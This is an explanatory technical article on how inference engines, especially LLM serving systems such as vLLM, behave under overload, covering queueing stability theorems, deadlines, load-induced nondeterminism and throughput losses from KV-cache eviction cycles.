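# Graceful degradation of inference engines under overload and deadlines, and why divergent behaviour is hard to rule out

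## What an inference engine does, and what can go wrong when it is overloaded

An inference engine is software that produces answers, either by running a reasoning procedure over stored knowledge or by running a trained model. It is overloaded when work arrives faster than it can finish it. A well-designed engine then gives fewer, later or rougher answers in a way its designers planned, and returns to normal when the load falls. A badly designed one may show divergent behaviour, such as piling up work without limit, staying slow long after the surge, or continuing to compute when it should have stopped.

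### Two families with one name

The older family grew out of expert systems, programs that gave advice (on medical diagnosis, for instance) by applying if–then rules to a store of facts. The engine in such a program runs a loop: find the rules whose conditions match the known facts, pick one, apply it, add whatever follows to the store, and start again. It stops when no rule yields anything new. With some rule sets that moment never comes. Give an engine the fact "0 is a number" and the rule "if n is a number, so is n + 1", and it will add facts until someone switches it off. Search programs, such as chess engines, belong to the same family, and so do programs for probabilistic inference, which estimate how likely something is given the evidence. Their running time depends on the problem, often in ways nobody can predict beforehand. (Some of them, the anytime algorithms, can stop early and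 still return a usable answer.)

The newer family runs trained models, and its most demanding members are LLM serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run one large language model for many users at once. Such an engine sits between the web interface and the low-level GPU code. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating these engines, lists their tasks as admission, scheduling, memory management and output processing. Each piece of text takes a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic, but the number of pieces the model will generate is not known in advance. So in both families, a job's size is usually unknown when the job arrives.

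### One request, from queue to answer

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The engine first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), records the arrival time and puts the request in a waiting queue. It then processes requests in steps. In each step, the scheduler picks some requests, the GPU runs the model once over all of them, and the engine adds the new tokens to their answers and checks which answers are complete.

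The engine begins each request with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, in one pass or in several chunks, and produces the first token of the answer. For every token, each layer of the model also computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that it uses to process all later tokens. The engine keeps them in GPU memory as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

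The next phase is decode, in which the model produces one token per step and each new token adds its own entry to the cache. Decode ends when the model emits an end token, when a stop phrase appears, or when the answer reaches its length limit. Only the length limit guarantees an end, because the model may never emit an end token or a stop phrase. When decode ends, the engine returns the request's memory to a common pool.

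Prefill and decode use different parts of the GPU heavily. Prefill processes many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode processes one token per request at each step, and each step requires loading all the model's weights from memory, so most of the time is spent moving data. Engines process requests in batches because loading the weights once and using them for fifty requests takes little longer than using them for one.

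Early systems filled a batch and admitted no new requests until its longest answer was finished, so the slots of shorter answers sat idle. The serving system Orca introduced continuous batching, in which a finished request can leave and a waiting one can join after any step. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating LLM serving, credits continuous batching with keeping the batch full. Operators still limit how many tokens are processed in a step. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions limits between 256 and 2,048 tokens. At the largest of these, a 10,000-token prompt needs at least five steps. The vLLM scheduler that Gordic describes serves requests already in decode first and gives new requests what remains of the limit, so mostly new requests wait when the system is busy.

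Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025), in *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models*, write the total delay of one request as

time in system = waiting time + prefill time + (number of output tokens × time per output token).

Suppose prefill takes half a second and the model writes 400 tokens at 25 milliseconds each. With no waiting, the full answer takes 10.5 seconds. The time to first token is the waiting time plus the prefill time, and overload can lengthen the wait without limit.

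Each request's cache takes up memory and grows as the engine produces tokens. Mitzenmacher and Shahout put the cache of a single 512-token request to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at about 2.3 gigabytes. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) models a request with a prompt of *p* tokens that has produced *j* tokens as taking up *p* + *j* + 1 places in memory, with the last one reserved for the next token. If an engine whose GPU has room for 100,000 tokens admits 60 requests with prompts of 1,000 tokens each, they fill about 60% of the memory. If all 60 produce tokens at the same pace, they overflow the memory once each has produced 666, even if no further request arrives. The engine must then evict a request, which means discarding its cache and recomputing it later.

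### Arrival rate and capacity

The simplest model of a queue leaves all of this out. Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at an average rate λ. One server handles them one at a time, in order of arrival, and can complete μ a second on average, with service times that vary at random (exponentially distributed, in the standard version). The waiting line has no maximum length. As long as λ is below μ, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

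T = 1 / (μ − λ).

For an engine that can complete 10 requests a second, this gives:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time in system | Mean number of requests in system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 4 |
| 9 | 1 s | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 s | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 s | 99 |
| 10 | no finite mean | no finite mean |

The last column is the arrival rate times the mean time, a relation known as Little's law that holds far beyond this model. The mean time rises most steeply near the limit of 10 arrivals a second. Going from 5 to 9 arrivals a second adds 0.8 seconds to the mean, while going from 9 to 9.9 adds 9 seconds. Above the limit, the backlog grows by the difference between the arrival rate and the limit, so at 12 arrivals a second it gains two requests every second, or 7,200 in an hour.

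Changing the order in which jobs are served can reduce the delay. In a table that Mitzenmacher and Shahout reproduce, for a server with a mean service time of 1 and a load of 95%, the mean time in the system is 20 under first come, first served. It falls to 5.5 if the server always works on the job with the least work left, and to 8.3 if it has only rough predictions of job length. Reordering doesn't raise the server's capacity, so at 12 arrivals a second the backlog still grows. In a real LLM serving engine, however, capacity depends on how the scheduler fills its batches and how much work eviction discards.

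### Four promises

People who call an engine "robust under load" may have any of four promises in mind:

- The backlog stays bounded. (Queueing theorists call this stability.)
- Service recovers after a surge.
- Each answer meets its deadline.
- The content of an answer does not depend on how busy the engine was.

An engine can keep one of these while it breaks another, as the simple queue shows. At 9.5 requests a second, the backlog is stable and averages 19 requests, but with a deadline of one second, 61% of answers are late. Time in the system is exponentially distributed in this model, so the share of late answers is e^(−(μ − λ)), which falls to 0.7% at 5 requests a second.

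An engine can also give decent service to the users it accepts during a permanent overload, while those it refuses go unserved. If 12 requests arrive per second and the engine turns away a quarter of them at random, it accepts 9 per second, and those spend a mean of one second in the system.

Recovery from overload takes time even when nothing is broken. If 15 requests a second arrive for one minute at the engine with a capacity of 10 a second, it ends the minute about 300 requests behind. If arrivals then drop to 9 a second, the backlog shrinks by one request a second and takes five minutes to clear. In a metastable failure, the backlog may never clear, because the poor service itself generates the load that keeps it poor.

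Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HiLO*, describe a failed recovery from overload at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A new feature had increased the number of calls to a shared service that ran models. In one datacenter, already close to its capacity, a load spike of under ten minutes pushed that service over its limit. The service cut back its own work, as designed, and stayed available, but its callers kept sending requests. The share of queries that got an identical response when repeated under the same conditions, which Bing's engineers track, fell from about 90% to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover. For another two days, the relevance of results dipped whenever load rose, until engineers deployed a fix that reduced the extra calls. A monitor that checked only whether the service was up would have missed nearly all of this. This is a single incident, which Risvik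 and colleagues use to motivate the system they built afterwards.

The same model, given the same prompt and random seed, often writes different answers, and load is a large part of the reason. Computers round when they add decimals, so the order of addition can change the result: in double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. The order in which a GPU program adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, and *CoRun* (2026) traces the batch's shape to when other requests arrive, how long their prompts are and how far they have progressed. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

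Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes nondeterministic outputs to unpredictable changes in load, which change the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A common explanation used to be GPU parallelism itself, but the post shows that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives bitwise identical results.

Engineers can remove the effect by using GPU programs that give the same result at any batch size, but these run slower, as the measurements in *CoRun* confirm. *CoRun* instead proposes padding every decode batch to one fixed size. Even then, as *Vosti* (2026) points out, an answer can change depending on whether the engine kept a request's cache or recomputed it. The slower programs can also affect the other promises. If they cut capacity from 10 requests a second to 9, an engine that receives 9.5 a second will have a backlog that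 grows without limit.

### Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation is a planned, bounded loss of quality, speed or coverage under overload, with a return to normal afterwards. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) formalizes the idea by replacing a program's single specification with an ordered family of them, in which the program must meet a stricter specification when more constraints hold. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Garlan and colleagues, 2024) treats degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement and recovery as strengthening it again. In its example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of a lost pipe within 5 seconds in clear water, but the limit loosens to 15 seconds when the water is murky and tightens again when the view clears. An LLM serving engine might likewise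 go from "a full answer within ten seconds" to "a short answer within ten seconds".

On this view, a degraded engine still has a requirement to meet, unlike one that is merely failing slowly. It also means that many planned fallbacks deliberately give up the promise about content. For example, a request sent at a busy time may get a shorter answer than it would have at a quieter one. The operator can still promise that the change stays within limits someone chose and checked beforehand.

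(Research on scheduling with predictions uses the same phrase for something else. There, as Mitzenmacher and Shahout explain, a scheduler degrades gracefully if its delays worsen only in proportion to the errors in the predicted job lengths.)

### Kinds of deadline

How late an engine can acceptably answer depends on how useful a late answer is. A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the whole system, as when a car's controller brakes too late. It is firm if a late answer is useless but harmless and the system carries on, as when a bid reaches an auction after it has closed. It is soft if a late answer is merely less useful, as with most chatbot replies.

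The engine should drop late work at once if the deadline is firm. If the deadline is soft, the work may still be worth finishing, but this takes time from later work. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (Chen, Günzel and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A job arrives every 4 time units, is due before the next one arrives, and needs either 2 or 3 units of processing, with equal probability. Higher-priority work leaves only 2 units free in the first period and 3 in the second. If the first job needs 3 units, it misses its deadline and runs for one unit into the second period. A second job that also needs 3 units then misses its deadline too, although it would have finished on time if the engine had dropped the first. Under overload, finishing late jobs can turn one late answer into a long run of them.

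### "It has not happened" and "it cannot happen"

The change behind the Bing incident had passed a test on a fraction of the traffic, where capacity was sufficient. The problem appeared only when engineers fully deployed the change in a datacenter that was already near capacity.

Testing at full load would have been better, but it also has limits. Suppose the earlier engine, with a capacity of 10 requests a second, is tested for ten minutes at 10.1, a rate at which its backlog grows forever. The backlog is expected to grow by 60 requests during the test, but chance variation in arrivals and service has a standard deviation of about 110, so the result looks much like that of a healthy engine at 9.9. A day-long test would distinguish the two. Failures with rare triggers are harder to detect. A thousand test surges without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure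 in about one surge out of 330, and that assumes the test surges resemble the real ones.

Showing that a failure cannot happen requires a proof covering every load the engine could meet, including loads nobody has tried. Such a proof holds only when its assumptions do. The queue formula above assumes that arrivals do not depend on delay. If users resend requests when responses are slow, the arrival rate rises as the queue grows, and the formula no longer applies.

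Hard deadlines have the same problem. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) observes that if a hard real-time system must always meet its deadlines, no such system exists, because anyone can take a hammer to the hardware. It considers a narrower definition, software that meets every deadline as long as the hardware works, but objects that this would hardly reassure a person whom a missed deadline could kill. Requiring the system to give warning is not enough either, because a useless system could comply by immediately announcing, every time, that it will miss its deadline. A guarantee must therefore also specify a minimum amount of useful work. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) recommends designing for missed deadlines even where analysis has shown that every task will finish on time. For example, if the task that computes a motor's next command runs late, the previous command should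 still be in the buffer for the motor to use.

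## When the queue stays bounded: stability conditions for language model serving

A bounded backlog is the guarantee with the most mathematical support. Like the simple queue, an LLM serving engine should keep its backlog bounded whenever requests arrive more slowly than it can finish them. The rate at which it can finish them depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers, the GPU's memory and how the scheduler fills each batch, so nobody can just look it up. Two groups of researchers have derived formulas for this rate, one starting from memory and the other from processing time.

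### What stability means

Both groups treat the engine as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The state is the list of unfinished requests and how far each has got. The engine is stable if this chain is positive recurrent, which means that the average time to get from any state to any other is finite, even from a million unfinished requests to none.

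A simple queue that can complete 10 requests a second is positive recurrent at 9 arrivals a second, meaning that it is certain to empty again and the average time until it does is finite. At exactly 10 arrivals a second, it is still certain to empty eventually, but the average time is infinite, so it counts as unstable. At 10.1, there is a chance that it never empties again.

Positive recurrence does not set a maximum backlog, because even a stable queue will eventually reach any given length.

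Proofs of stability usually rely on a drift argument and rarely calculate the return time. The argument uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that measures the outstanding work and can never be negative. One shows that whenever V is above some level, each step of the system lowers it on average by at least a fixed amount. This average change is called the drift. If V starts at 300 and loses at least 1 a second on average while above the level, it must come back under the level within 300 seconds on average, because otherwise it would drop below zero. Only finitely many states lie under the level, so the chain keeps returning to the same finite set of states, and positive recurrence follows.

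For the simple queue, V can be the number of requests in the system. With 9 arrivals and 10 completions a second, V falls by one a second on average whenever the server is busy. This choice works badly for an LLM serving engine, because the engine can run at full capacity for several seconds without finishing a request.

### Memory as the limit

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, instead count memory multiplied by time. A request that keeps 1,000 tokens in the KV cache for one engine step uses 1,000 token-steps. An engine with room for M tokens can supply at most M token-steps per step, whatever mix of requests it serves.

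Let s be the length of the prompt, o the length of the answer and c the size of the chunks in which the engine reads the prompt. During prefill the request occupies c tokens, then 2c, and so on up to s. During decode it occupies s + 1, then s + 2, up to s + o. Adding all of these gives the request's lifetime memory use:

g(s, o) = [(1 + s/c)s + 2os + (1 + o)o] / 2.

A prompt of 1,024 tokens, read in chunks of 512, uses 512 + 1,024 = 1,536 token-steps in prefill. If the answer has 400 tokens, decode uses another 489,800. Decode dominates because it lasts 400 steps, while prefill lasts two. The total includes a term proportional to the square of the answer's length, since a longer answer stays in memory longer and also takes up more of it.

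If a step takes τ seconds, the engine supplies M/τ token-steps a second, so its capacity in requests per second is

μ = M / (τ × mean of g).

If requests arrive faster than μ, the backlog grows without bound under any scheduler, because the requests need more token-steps than the GPU can provide. Nie and colleagues also prove that the engine is stable if requests arrive more slowly than μ(1 − δ), where δ is the share of memory the largest possible request uses. This holds for any work-conserving scheduler, meaning one that never leaves capacity idle while there is work it could do.

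The stability proof is a drift argument on V, the number of token-steps that all unfinished requests still need. A step with U tokens in memory lowers V by exactly U. When the backlog is long, U is at least M(1 − δ), because if more than δM of memory were free, any waiting request would fit and a work-conserving scheduler would have admitted one. New arrivals add λ × τ × (mean of g) to V per step on average, where λ is the arrival rate. If λ is below μ(1 − δ), this is less than each step removes during a long backlog, so V drifts down.

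Nie and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3-8B in vLLM, using an A100 GPU with room for 131,000 cached tokens. In one workload, they drew prompt and answer lengths independently and uniformly between 10 and 1,600 tokens, with chunks of 512. Both lengths average 805 tokens, and the mean of g is about 1.08 million token-steps. The median step took 0.0372 seconds, so the GPU could supply about 3.52 million token-steps a second, enough for about 3.26 requests a second. The largest possible request has 3,200 tokens, or 2.4% of the memory, so the guaranteed rate is about 3.18 requests a second.

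To find the real capacity, they sent requests faster than the GPU could handle them and counted completions, leaving out the start and end of the run. The GPU completed 3.39 requests a second. At arrival rates of 1 and 3 a second the queue usually stayed at five requests or fewer, while at 5, 20 and 50 it grew roughly in a straight line. The other workloads gave these results, in requests per second:

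| Workload | Predicted | Measured | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and answers equally long on average | 3.263 | 3.387 | 3.7% |
| Prompts twice as long | 3.956 | 3.650 | 8.4% |
| Answers twice as long | 2.902 | 2.969 | 2.3% |
| First half long prompts, second half long answers | 3.385 | 3.137 | 7.9% |
| LongBench v2 (questions with long contexts) | 0.561 | 0.610 | 8.0% |
| Eight GPUs, equal lengths | 25.81 | 26.71 | 3.4% |
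| Prompts eight times as long, slowest 5% of steps discarded | 4.977 | 5.470 | 9.0% |
| Prompts eight times as long, slowest 10% of steps discarded | 5.862 | 5.470 | 7.2% |

(The 3.385 in the fourth row looks like a slip. The paper's own formula gives about 3.35, which would make the gap 6.7%.)

The prediction errors are small for such a simple formula. The largest is 9.0%, for the workload with very long prompts, where about 30% of the steps formed a long tail of slower ones and no single step time was typical. Nie and colleagues therefore discarded the slowest steps before averaging. Depending on how many are discarded, the prediction goes from 9.0% too low to 7.2% too high.

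Overestimating the rate a GPU can sustain is worse for an operator than underestimating it, because an overestimate can produce an endless backlog, while an underestimate wastes some GPUs. When prompts were twice as long as answers, even the guaranteed rate was 3.86 requests a second, above the 3.65 that the GPU managed. An operator who trusted the guarantee and accepted 3.8 requests a second would fall behind by about 540 requests an hour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every step takes the same time. Nie and colleagues suggest planning for a target such as 90% of μ. That margin would have covered every overestimate in the table, though only just with long prompts (3.56 against 3.65).

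Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, derive nearly the same upper limit. Their formula leaves out the memory used during prefill, which is about 0.1% of the total in the example above. Their scheduler differs in that it sets a fixed cap on how many requests of each type it admits per step, even if memory is free, so that requests don't all grow large at the same time. They prove that when answer lengths are known in advance, this keeps the queue stable without any eviction, provided each cap exceeds that type's arrival rate and the admitted requests still fit in memory.

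The proof needs those numbers to be whole, which restricts it severely. In the example from Nie and colleagues, about one request arrives every eight steps. Rounding that rate up to one request per step would require room for about 1.08 million tokens, eight times what the GPU has. When answer lengths are unknown, Dong and Cao drop the requirement, but they then prove a limit on the expected number of memory overflows, not that the queue stays bounded.

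### Processing time as the limit

Dai and colleagues leave memory aside and ask how many tokens a GPU can process per second. They found that the time for a step rises like a staircase. For CodeLlama-34B on one A100, it is close to 11.28 milliseconds plus 35.47 milliseconds for every block of 128 tokens, with a partly filled block costing as much as a full one. This gives:

| Tokens in the step | Time for the step | Tokens per second |
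| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.75 ms | 21 |
| 128 | 46.75 ms | 2,738 |
| 512 | 153.16 ms | 3,343 |
| 1,024 | 295.04 ms | 3,471 |

The GPU therefore processes tokens fastest when each step is filled to the operator's token limit. If requests require more tokens per second, counting both prompts and answers, than full steps can process, the backlog grows under every scheduler. If they require fewer, any work-conserving scheduler is stable, meaning any scheduler that fills each step to the token limit whenever enough tokens are available, mixing prefill and decode if necessary.

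This suffices because a large enough backlog always fills a step. Every unfinished request can contribute at least one token to the next step, and no request can exceed the model's maximum length, so a large backlog of tokens must belong to many requests. When steps are full, the engine runs at its top speed, which is higher than the arrival rate, and the backlog tends to shrink. The order of service hardly matters. The main proof assumes that later requests can't overtake an earlier one indefinitely, but a second proof, for a single server, doesn't need this assumption. The result also extends to several identical servers, whether the load balancer assigns requests at random or sends each one to the shortest queue.

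Two well-known schedulers fail the test because they never mix prefill and decode in one step. NVIDIA's FasterTransformer engine gives priority to decode, so new prompts wait while any request is still producing its answer. A step may then carry five tokens and take as long as one with 128. When any prompts were waiting, the original vLLM processed only those. If short prompts kept arriving, most steps were nearly empty, and requests in decode waited for their next token.

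In an experiment with CodeLlama-34B on an A100, Dai and colleagues sent 14 requests a second, averaging 129 prompt tokens and 112 answer tokens each. This load was about 3,374 tokens a second, or 97% of the capacity in the last row of the table above. The queue kept growing under both schedulers, while Orca and Sarathi-Serve, two systems that do mix the phases, achieved higher throughput at the same load. The experiment therefore shows that the two schedulers fall short of the maximum, but the load was too close to the limit to show by how much. Current vLLM is work-conserving when it splits prompts into chunks.

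A scheduler that maximizes throughput doesn't necessarily keep waits short. On recorded traffic from a coding service, at 1.2 requests a second, the original vLLM had a median latency 12% below Orca's, but its slowest 1% of requests took longer than Orca's. Sarathi-Serve was faster than both.

### When a full batch is the wrong batch

Many operators limit the number of requests in a step as well as the number of tokens. A request in decode counts as one request but contributes only one token, so with a limit of 100 requests, a step that contains only decode can't carry more than 100 tokens, even if the token limit is in the thousands. Capacity is then no longer a single number, because it depends on the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens.

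Dai and colleagues constructed a case in which filling every step makes things worse. CodeLlama-34B can process at most 100 requests per step, and a request with a 290-token prompt and a 990-token answer arrives every 467.5 milliseconds. Between arrivals, the GPU can run exactly ten steps of 128 tokens, so it keeps up if each step contains 29 prompt tokens and 99 answer tokens. Sarathi-Serve with a token limit of 128 produces this mixture, and its queue stayed bounded.

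With a token limit of 1,024, Sarathi-Serve's queue grew. At this limit, the system reads the whole prompt in one step of about 153 milliseconds, during which the other 99 requests advance by one token each. Three shorter steps would have advanced them by three tokens each in the same time. By the step-time formula, each request then takes about 570 milliseconds of engine time, but a new one arrives every 467.5 milliseconds.

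The success at 128 tokens is fragile because the test puts the load exactly at the limit and spaces the arrivals evenly. The failure at 1,024 tokens is clear-cut, since each request takes about 22% more time than is available. It is an open question whether some adaptive scheduler could be stable at every load that the two limits allow in principle.

### Agents whose calls go in circles

An AI agent often makes several model calls to handle one user request, and the calls may run on different servers. Dai and colleagues prove that work-conserving scheduling is still enough for stability if work flows between servers in one direction only and every server's load is below its capacity. The first server becomes stable and passes work on as fast as it arrives, then the next server does the same, and so on. The same holds when a call splits into parallel calls whose results the agent later merges.

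Loops within one server are harmless too. If a checking step sends 30% of answers back for another attempt, each request needs about 1.43 attempts on average (1/0.7), and the operator only has to count all of these attempts in the load.

The guarantee fails when servers send work to each other. Dai and colleagues show this by adapting a network that Rybko and Stolyar analysed in 1992. Server 1 specializes in finding products and server 2 in writing to customers. Each request begins with a short task on one server and ends with a long task on the other. Product searches start on server 1, and complaints start on server 2. Short tasks average 64 tokens and long ones 544. On each server, short tasks take about 9.5% of the time and long tasks about 80.5%, for a total load of 90%. Both servers give priority to their long tasks, which seems sensible because those requests are nearly finished.

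1. Suppose a pile of long complaint tasks has built up on server 1. Server 1 works on these, and the short search tasks that arrive there have to wait.
2. Server 2 now receives no searches. It deals with each new complaint's short task at once and sends the complaint on to server 1. The pile on server 1 therefore keeps getting new work, 80.5% as fast as server 1 can clear it, and lasts about five times as long as it would otherwise.
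3. When the pile is finally gone, server 1 turns to the short search tasks that have accumulated. They take little time each, so almost all of them reach server 2 in a rush, where they become long tasks.
4. Server 2 works on these and leaves new complaints waiting, so server 1 runs out of long tasks. The situation is the same as at the start with the servers swapped, except that the pile is about four times as large.

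The factors of five and four come from a fluid approximation, which ignores chance. The two kinds of long task in effect take turns, because while one server is busy with its long tasks, it delays the work that generates the other server's long tasks. Each kind needs 80.5% of the time, so together they need 161%.

In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, the number of unprocessed tokens grew without limit. The network was stable at the same load when they reversed the priorities so that each server did its short tasks first. They recommend assigning calls to servers so that work flows one way. Where this is impossible, they point to schedulers that adapt to the state of the queues. Researchers have proved some of these schedulers stable for conventional networks but have not yet adapted them to networks of LLM servers.

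The original network can also be unstable under the wrong priorities even though each processor's load is below 100%, as *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012) notes. Gamarnik and Katz (2007) credit the first such examples to Kumar and Seidman, Lu and Kumar, and Rybko and Stolyar. Bramson's *Stability of queueing networks* (2008) discusses many more. Before these examples, queueing theorists had been too optimistic about the stability of work-conserving networks in general, because the few kinds they could solve exactly were all stable.

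These instabilities can be very hard to find by testing. Dai (2000), in *Stability of Open Multiclass Queueing Networks via Fluid Models*, describes a network of three stations with loads of 90%, 90% and 30%, in which each job makes nine station visits in total. With random arrivals and service times, the average queues at the two busy stations were 41 and 92 jobs over a simulation of 1,000 time units, and 4,993 and 7,107 over one of 100,000. These stations were working only about 77% of the time, because each kept running out of work while jobs were stuck at the other. A second version, with no randomness, built up queues of thousands of jobs when it started with two jobs at the first station. When it started empty, its average queues stayed below one job over 100,000 time units, so a load test that began with an idle system would not have revealed the instability.

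### What the theorems assume

All these results for LLM serving engines assume that request lengths follow a fixed distribution, which an operator must know to apply the formulas. If the answers in the 1,600-token example became twice as long and nothing else changed, the mean of g would rise 2.8-fold and capacity would fall from 3.26 requests a second to about 1.17. The measurements by Nie and colleagues show a smaller effect. An engine that receives 3.3 requests a second is stable when prompts are longer than answers, but falls behind by about 1,200 requests an hour when answers are longer than prompts. The formula for mixed workloads gives a correct long-run average, but the engine can still be overloaded for hours within that period.

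Both groups also simplify how long a step takes, but they justify this differently. Nie and colleagues treat the time as constant because attention (the part of the computation that reads the KV cache) takes up most of it when memory is full, and a full cache always takes about as long to read. Dai and colleagues let the time depend only on the number of tokens processed, because attention takes up little of it for requests of moderate length. They acknowledge that with long answers or large batches the time also depends on how much is in the cache, and their theorems don't cover that case. The problems with very long prompts in the table of measurements suggest that the simplification is already becoming inaccurate at eight prompt tokens per answer token.

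The memory theorem requires requests to be small compared with the GPU's memory. If the largest request allowed took up half of it, the theorem would guarantee stability only up to half of μ and would not show whether the system is stable between that rate and μ. The formula also applies only to a model on a single GPU or to identical copies of it. With measured values for memory and step time, it can be extended to a group of GPUs that split each layer's work. Systems that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs are networks of queues, and Nie and colleagues leave the formula for these to future work.

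Another assumption is that a scheduler which runs out of GPU memory can move some caches to main memory without overhead. Nie and colleagues argue that such moves are rare, because vLLM by default uses only 90% of the GPU's memory. But *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models* points out that an interrupted request's cache must either stay in GPU memory, take time to transfer, or be recomputed. In the simulations in *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, where evicted requests started over, backlogs built up at arrival rates below the nominal capacity.

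Finally, the theorems for LLM serving engines assume that the number of requests arriving in one time slot is independent of the numbers in other slots. In networks, the pattern of arrivals alone can determine whether the backlog stays bounded. *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks* (Bramson, 2021) studies networks in which each station serves the newest job first. These networks are stable if jobs arrive completely at random and every station's load is below 100%. In Bramson's example, most jobs arrive in tight bunches separated by long gaps, and the number of jobs grows to infinity even though every station's load is still below 100%.

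Like the formula for the simple queue, the theorems assume that arrivals do not depend on delay, and this is the assumption most likely to fail during an overload. If slow responses lead users or programs to resend requests, V may drift upwards in the states where it must fall for the proof to hold.

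## Full memory: how eviction can waste up to half an engine's work

The memory-based stability proof requires each GPU step to reduce the backlog by the amount of work done in that step, which happens only if the engine never repeats work. Real engines repeat work when growing caches overflow the memory and force them to evict requests. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* presents a model in which evictions can settle into a permanent cycle, with the engine completing little more than half of what its memory would allow.

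### A model of a full engine

The model describes one GPU with room for M tokens. In its simplest version, every request has a prompt of s tokens and an answer of o tokens. Other hardware does the prefill, so a request arrives with its prompt already cached. Four things happen in each step:

1. Every active request produces one token and takes up one more place in memory. Requests that are now complete leave and free all their places.
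2. New requests join the queue.
3. If the remaining requests overflow the memory, the engine evicts the ones that have made the least progress until the rest fit. An evicted request loses its cache, rejoins the queue and later starts its answer from the beginning.
4. The engine admits waiting requests for as long as they fit. It keeps one place for each request's next token, but nothing for growth after that.

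The admission rule is greedy, since it depends only on the memory free at that moment. In the model used for the theorems, the queue never runs out and requests can be fractional, so neither chance nor rounding has any effect. The engine's state is then just a list of how many requests have produced no tokens, one token, two tokens and so on.

### Two ways to fill the same memory

Suppose M = 100,000, with prompts of 100 tokens and answers of 900. A request takes up 101 places when it starts and 1,000 in its last step, averaging 550.5.

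Suppose first that the requests are evenly staggered, with equally many at each point of their answers. The memory holds about 182 of them (100,000 / 550.5), and each stays for 900 steps, so about 0.20 finish per step, or one every five steps. The engine evicts nothing, because the places that finished requests free are exactly enough for the growth of the others and for the new arrivals. In general, this equilibrium completes

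x* = 2M / (o(2s + o + 1))

requests per step.

Now suppose all requests start together. The engine admits 990 of them (100,000 / 101). One step later each needs 102 places, so only 980 fit and the engine evicts ten. By the time the remaining requests have produced 450 tokens, 181 are left, and by the last step 100 are left. These finish together and free the entire memory, and the engine admits another 990. It has completed 100 requests in 900 steps, or about 0.11 per step, which is 45% fewer than when the requests were staggered.

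This is the paper's worst cycle, in which all active requests are always at the same point and fill the memory at every step. Only M / (s + o) requests finish every o steps, so the completion rate is M / (o(s + o)) per step. With the numbers above, that is 100,000 / (900 × 1,000), again 0.11. The paper proves that no other cycle in the model is slower.

The waste is even greater when counted in tokens, because the engine produces about 230,000 tokens over one cycle and throws away 140,000. An engine that reserved 1,000 places for every request from the start would run 100 requests at a time, evict nothing and complete exactly as many requests. So in the worst cycle, greedy admission gains nothing by using the memory that these reservations would leave empty.

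With prompts of s tokens and answers of o tokens, the worst cycle completes (2s + o + 1) / (2(s + o)) as much work as the staggered equilibrium. The fraction approaches one half when answers are much longer than prompts. With prompts of 900 tokens and answers of 100, the loss is only 5%.

### Why a full engine ends up in the worst cycle

The staggered equilibrium is unstable. In each step of the example, finished requests free about 202 places. The other requests take 181 of them by growing, which leaves 20, enough for the usual 0.20 of a new request. If the group that finishes is 10% larger than average, it frees 222 places. Growth still takes 181, so the engine now has room for twice as many new requests as usual. A group 10% above average has made way for one about 100% above average. A group 10% below average leaves room for almost no new requests at all. As a formula,

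new group = finishing group + o × (finishing group − average group) / (s + 1).

The paper follows a tiny engine all the way down, with room for 24 tokens, prompts of 2 and answers of 3. Its equilibrium has two requests at each point. The run starts slightly off balance:

| Step | Just admitted | One token produced | Two tokens produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
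| 2 | 2.06 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 2.06 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 3.04 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.52 | 3.04 |
| 6 | 4.14 | 2.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.20 | 2.24 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 4.80 |
| 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

After step 6, only 0.52 requests finish. They free 2.6 places, but the other 6.4 requests need 6.4 more places, so the engine evicts for the first time. From step 17 it repeats the pattern 8, 6, 4.8 forever and completes 1.6 requests per step instead of 2.

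The general proof tracks the difference in size between the largest and the smallest group. Until the first eviction, this difference never shrinks, and it grows by at least 1/(s + 1) of its current value whenever the largest or the smallest group finishes. Memory limits how large a group can be, so the growth must end in an overflow. Evictions then begin to eliminate whole groups. An eliminated group is never replaced, because no memory becomes free when it would have finished, so the engine admits no new requests. This continues until one group is left.

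Cycles with several surviving groups exist, but they are unstable too. In the tiny engine, one with two groups completes 1.85 requests per step. Only starting states that land exactly on a perfectly balanced pattern escape the worst cycle, and a state picked at random has probability zero of being one.

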